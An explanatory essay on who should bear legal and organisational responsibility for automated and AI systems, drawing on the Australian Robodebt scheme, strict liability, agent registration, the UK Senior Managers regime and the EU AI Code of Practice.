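Strict liability can also encourage precautions that would never come up in court. Suppose a company's delivery robots cause an average of $5 of harm to pedestrians per trip, and a sensor that costs $1 per trip would halve it. Under negligence law, the company may leave the sensor out if it doubts that an injured pedestrian could prove it should have fitted one. Under strict liability, it has a reason to fit the sensor anyway, because spending $1 saves $2.50 in compensation.

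The economist Steven Shavell identified a further effect in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Once the company has fitted the sensor and taken every other reasonable precaution, negligence law leaves pedestrians to bear the remaining $2.50. The company will then make a trip that earns it only $2, even though it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the company would cancel that trip. Both effects depend on the company having enough money or insurance to pay, since a firm that would go bankrupt has less reason to be careful.

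The first objection is that strict liability may discourage useful systems. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI detected more cancers than the standard method. If a hospital had to pay for every cancer missed with AI, but only for careless misses without it, the hospital could save money by returning to the standard method, even though it detects fewer cancers. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same rule to both methods or by compensating patients from a common fund.

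Insurance may also be hard to obtain. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could become an obstacle to using agents if there is no practical way to manage and insure the exposure. Car insurance works partly because most accidents are unrelated, whereas one faulty model update could produce claims against thousands of deployers on the same day. Insurers can respond with caps and exclusions, but then some victims would go unpaid.

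A deployer may also be paying for somebody else's mistake. It can try to recover the money from the provider, but a small shop usually has to accept a large AI company's standard terms. Sometimes no provider made an identifiable mistake. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, discuss agents built from components that pass safety checks separately but cause harm together. They measure a party's contribution as

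κ = P(harm with its decisions) − P(harm without them).

Suppose one tool reads customer records and another posts messages publicly. Together they give an agent a 20% chance of publishing private data, and removing either one reduces that chance to zero. Each tool's contribution is the full 20 percentage points, so the measure can't by itself divide responsibility between them. Hu and colleagues also ask what each party could reasonably have foreseen. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through certification or compensation, but did not. They accept that nobody can observe κ directly.

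In this example the deployer is best placed to foresee the danger because it chose to combine the tools. That is a good reason to let the victim claim from the deployer first and leave the deployer to pursue the providers. Strict liability is most justified for physical injuries to people who never agreed to deal with the machine, such as pedestrians. It would change little for the retailer, which must already honour customers' legal rights to refunds however careful it was.

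### Would registering agents help?

To apply any of these rules, someone must first find the organisation. In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed an independent register that would tie each AI agent to at least one legal person, a human or organisation that can be sued. Each agent would also carry machine-readable legal terms that software would check as the agent acted. Organisations would deal only with registered agents, and cancelling an agent's authority would work as a legal kill switch.

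A register of owners would have added nothing to Moffatt's case, because the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website. In Mobley's case, Workday is known and the employers can be identified. The parties disagree about what the law requires of each company and whether the software scored particular people. A register wouldn't resolve either question, though a reliable log of what the software did to each application would help with the second.

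Registration would be more useful when an agent comes from outside the institution. Suppose an unknown agent orders 400 coats from the retailer, has them delivered to a locker and cancels the payment, and the retailer doesn't know whom to sue. If it had accepted orders only from registered agents, it would at least have a name, and the register could have shown whether the agent's owner was insured. But a fraudster could register a shell company or steal another agent's credentials, so someone would have to verify the entries and keep them current.

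Criminals would not register their agents voluntarily, so the scheme would depend on banks, shops and websites turning unregistered agents away. That could also shut out hobbyists and small firms if registration were slow or expensive. Registration could sensibly be required at first only for agents that move money or sign contracts with strangers. Where the deployer is already known, it would be better to record what the agent did and which version of the software did it, rather than register the agent.

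## Who inside the institution should own the system?

Nobody disputes that the Australian government must pay for Robodebt, its unlawful scheme of automated welfare debts. Investigators have found it much harder to establish who within the government should have stopped it.

### How averaging replaced the officers

The Robodebt scheme involved two departments. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and law behind them. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the report's overview.

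DHS had long compared the income people declared with their tax records. If the two differed, an officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, DHS planned about 867,000 reviews covering three financial years, most of them online and without an officer. DHS told people to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the tax figure, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period and treated the result as their fortnightly income.

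Entitlement depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging could create debts from nothing. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims $500 a fortnight for the second half. The benefit stops once income reaches $900 a fortnight. Averaging gives her $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she truthfully declared no income. The system would demand

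13 × $500 = $6,500,

plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

She would then have to disprove the debt with payslips that might be five years old, although the DHS website had told people to keep them for six months. Many people never answered the letters, and in pilots in 2015 only about 40% made contact. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

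DHS had early evidence of the problem. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 DHS analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated manually. Some of those differences may have been small, but the analysis gave DHS good reason to keep officers involved.

### Legal advice, approval and warnings

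In late 2014, DSS's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the proposal would need new legislation. He agreed that the departments should develop it and work on the legal changes. By 3 March, the draft for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

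The departments then received a series of warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and the main welfare council describe wrong debts | DHS pauses the system to fix practical problems, while ministers defend it |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks whether averaging is lawful | DSS supplies new in-house advice that cites no statute or case, and the Ombudsman's report does not question legality |
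| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancel debts because averaging alone cannot prove them | DHS corrects those cases, does not appeal and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | DSS never has the draft finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for averaging in a court case | DHS recalculates that person's debt and seeks a further opinion |
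| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agrees that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government announces the end of the practice in November |

The government later wrote off $1.751 billion in debts and refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000.

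Compensation came separately, through two class action settlements. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first distributed about $112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved the second, worth $475 million, on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the second settlement, receiving an average of $3,800 each, and that the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should begin before the end of 2026.

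### Why responsibility was hard to fix

Australian law attributed the benefits computer's decisions to the head of the responsible department, so someone was formally accountable for every debt. In practice, the Department of Human Services (DHS) understood the program, the Department of Social Services (DSS) understood the law, and ministers had the authority to approve the scheme, with each relying on assurances from the others.

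The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, engaged in corrupt conduct in 2015 by misleading DSS officials about whether the scheme would involve averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, did so in 2017 by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Morrison and the former head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because courts cannot use key admissions made during the investigation, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence.

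The two inquiries disagree about what people believed. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the proposal no longer needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that several officials honestly came to believe this, because staff had long used averaging as a last resort after looking for better evidence. It also thought Morrison was entitled to rely on his department's sign-off. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers had no time to repeat the experts' work.

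That defence is reasonable for a minister but less convincing for people further down the chain, who had more time and fewer proposals to check. It also shows why corruption is too narrow a test of ownership. The commission noted that serious maladministration is not necessarily corrupt. An official who never asks for the final version of an unwelcome legal opinion may be honest and still fail to do the job.

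Other consequences were limited. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended allowing disciplinary declarations against former staff and agency heads. It also recommended attaching legal advice to proposals that go to Cabinet, and the government had done so by February 2026. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek announced that the government would publish the chapter, sealed since 2023, that named the six people.

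### A named manager who must take reasonable steps

British financial regulation can hold individuals responsible without proof of corruption, but it does not blame them automatically. The Senior Managers regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how easily executives could blame collective decisions. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give the regulator a written statement of what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

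Regulators have already applied the regime to a manager responsible for a computer system. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. A manager who buys an AI agent from an outside company could face the same criticism for accepting the supplier's word that it was ready.

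Under this duty, an investigator of Robodebt would need to prove only that a competent manager would have had the 2018 draft advice finalised and acted on it, not that anyone knew averaging was unlawful. But managers may start collecting paperwork to protect themselves. A folder of supplier certificates can look like diligence even if nobody has tested the system.

### Australia's accountable officials

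Since September 2024, Australian government policy has required agencies to name "accountable officials" for AI. These officials implement the policy and tell the central digital agency about new high-risk uses. An agency can split the role among several people, and an official who implements the policy across a department may not control any particular system. The December 2025 version of the policy therefore added an accountable owner for each use of AI it covers.

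This second role is more useful to someone with a complaint, because it connects a name to a system. But the policy covers only AI. Robodebt's calculation was simple division, so a similar scheme today might not need an owner under the policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for all automation, which would close that gap.

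### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI covers companies that build the most capable models. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for severe, large-scale risks into four parts and describes an allocation that satisfies it:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
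| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking how they manage risk | An executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate |

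The person who runs the risky work should own the risk, and someone else should monitor it. If a safety officer owned the risk instead, the head of product could launch a dangerous feature and leave the safety officer to answer for it.

The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this division as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification. It interprets the wording in light of its purpose and related law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. Companies must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. They must also promote a culture in which the people responsible can take a balanced approach to risk, and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, without which they have little control.

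The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act in other ways, and the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. A retailer could use the same division of responsibility, with the operations director as owner and internal audit providing assurance.

### Matching responsibility to control

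All three models work only if the named person can do something about the system. A fair test is to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had four things:

- authority to change the decision or the system
- information that would reveal the problem
- time to consider it
- a working means of stopping the system.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when institutions ignore this. The nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

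One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. They concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. The presidential commission also found that a similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that the manufacturer had not passed on its own engineers' warnings about how operators might respond.

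The operators had the authority and the means to turn the water down, but their information was misleading. They should answer for how they followed their training, and the people who designed the panel and held back the warnings should answer for the rest.

Any means of stopping the system must also work in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory reviews from effective gates. The software can still act after a reviewer records a rejection in an advisory review, whereas a rejection at an effective gate changes what the software can do next. For example, a clerk has no control over a payment if the payment system never reads the log where the clerk's rejection is recorded.

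The test has to apply before the system starts, because otherwise executives could escape responsibility by staying ignorant. If nobody has all four things for a particular risk, whoever authorises the system must either supply them or leave that task to people. An executive who could have arranged regular error reports but chose not to is responsible for that choice. The organisation remains liable to the people it harms, whatever it decides about its staff's responsibility.

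### Who answers for the refund agent?

Four people or teams at the retailer might plausibly own the refund agent, and each controls something different.

| | Authority | Information | Time | Means to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Can change instructions and tests | Sees test results, complaints and known faults | Works on the agent every day | Can restore an earlier version |
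| Security team | Can restrict credentials | Sees access records, but not whether a refund was fair | Has someone on call | Can cut off access within minutes |
| Approving clerk | Can refuse or approve one refund | Sees one case at a time | Has two minutes per case | Can stop a payment, but not the agent |
| Operations director | Can set limits, add staff or withdraw the agent | Sees what others report | Has perhaps an hour a month | Can order the others to stop it |

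The product manager should keep the instructions in line with the returns policy, test every new version and report serious faults. The security team should make sure that the credentials enforce the spending limits and that revocation works at night and on holidays. The security team should not have to answer for a refund that was within the limits but unfair.

The clerk should look at each case honestly and report any pattern that seems wrong. If the screen hides the customer's message, or the agent never passes on the requests it refuses, the clerk cannot answer for mistakes that only those records would reveal.

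The operations director should be the accountable person, because only the director can decide whether the savings justify the risk, settle a dispute between the product manager and the security team, and pay for more reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that no responsible director could authorise an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. An hour a month may be enough to run a mature service with reliable reports, but not to launch a new one. A director who can't find more time should give the role to someone senior who can.

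If the product manager ignored notice that the retailer had extended its returns period, he or she was at fault for the three weeks of wrongful refusals that followed. If the notice never arrived, the director was at fault for failing to connect the people who write the policy with the people who maintain the agent. The clerk did nothing wrong by trusting a rule that the retailer displayed on the screen.

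### One owner or several?

Sharing responsibility can leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. Darley and Latané tested this in 1968 by letting students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% sought help before it ended. Of those who believed four others were listening, 31% did. If five people each act independently with a probability of 31%, the chance that at least one acts is

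1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%.

On these figures, four extra people add nothing. Unlike strangers in separate rooms, colleagues can agree in advance who will respond, which amounts to naming an owner.

Naming one person as the owner has its own risks. A company can dismiss the owner after a scandal and keep the same system, budget and targets. An owner who expects to take all the blame also has a reason to hide bad news, or to block a useful system whose benefits will go to other people. No individual understands the law, the software and the customers equally well.

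Written duties and the reasonable-steps standard reduce these risks, because an owner who asked the right questions and acted on the answers has a defence. The best arrangement is probably one person accountable for the whole system, with separate duties for those who control its parts and an independent auditor who reports to the board. If two departments run a system together, as DHS and DSS did, they should still choose one owner. That person needs access to the other department's legal advice and the power to pause the system in both departments.

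Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, describes "unowned judgment", in which an AI system shapes an important decision and nobody is prepared to take responsibility for it. For example, a scientist reviewing a paper might submit a model's criticism without being able to defend it. Ye proposes checkpoints at which a person must be able to explain a judgment, endorse it, respond to challenges and correct it if it is wrong. The proposal rests on two illustrative cases, not on a trial in an organisation. It still gives the retailer a good way to choose the agent's owner, since someone who can't explain why the agent refuses certain refunds isn't ready for the role, whatever their job title.

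### When the owner leaves

Ownership of Robodebt changed hands several times. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Andrew Whitecross, a DSS official who had advised that the scheme needed legislation, returned to his usual post before ministers approved it and no longer took part in the decision. Someone else took over Withnell's responsibility for the DHS branch concerned in early 2016, months before the full online launch. When people who know about a problem move on, their successors may take over a working system without learning about the problem.

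An outgoing owner should hand over the system's passwords and a record of the authority grant, unresolved complaints, recent incidents, overdue reviews and all legal advice, including drafts. British financial firms must already take reasonable steps to give new senior managers the information they need. The successor should accept the role in writing, preferably after testing the stop procedure, and should be able to refuse it until someone fixes a known fault. The former owner should still answer for decisions made before the handover.

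If an owner leaves without notice, a deputy named in the grant can take over briefly, perhaps for two weeks, with lower spending limits. If nobody has accepted the role by then, the retailer can switch the agent off and let clerks handle refunds. A benefits agency should keep paying existing benefits, because people would miss their rent without them, but suspend new debts, penalties and cuts until the system has an owner.

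### How to audit an owner

A low number of incidents is weak evidence of good ownership, because the owner may have been lucky or may have discouraged staff from reporting problems. Auditors should examine what the owner did with the information available, starting with warnings. They could measure how long the owner took to investigate each serious complaint, successful appeal and staff concern from the past year and to correct its cause.

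Several tribunal members rejected Robodebt debts for the same reason. DHS could report that it had obeyed each decision, but an auditor who grouped the decisions by reason would have seen that DHS was correcting individual debts without changing the method. The retailer can group its overturned refusals by reason in the same way.

Drills test whether the owner can stop the system. An auditor could send a realistic alarm on a Sunday and time how long the owner takes to pause the agent, or reject a test payment and check that the software can't send it. If all four drills in a year succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as about 47%, at 95% confidence. Drills are therefore more useful for finding a broken procedure than for showing that a procedure is reliable.

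The auditor needs direct access to documents and staff, because an owner who controls the evidence can influence the findings. DHS employees contributed heavily to the Ombudsman's 2017 report, and DHS never took delivery of a critical report it had commissioned from PricewaterhouseCoopers. The auditor should also check how the organisation treated owners who paused a system over a false alarm. If their bonuses or promotions suffered, the next owner will probably wait for more proof before pausing a system.
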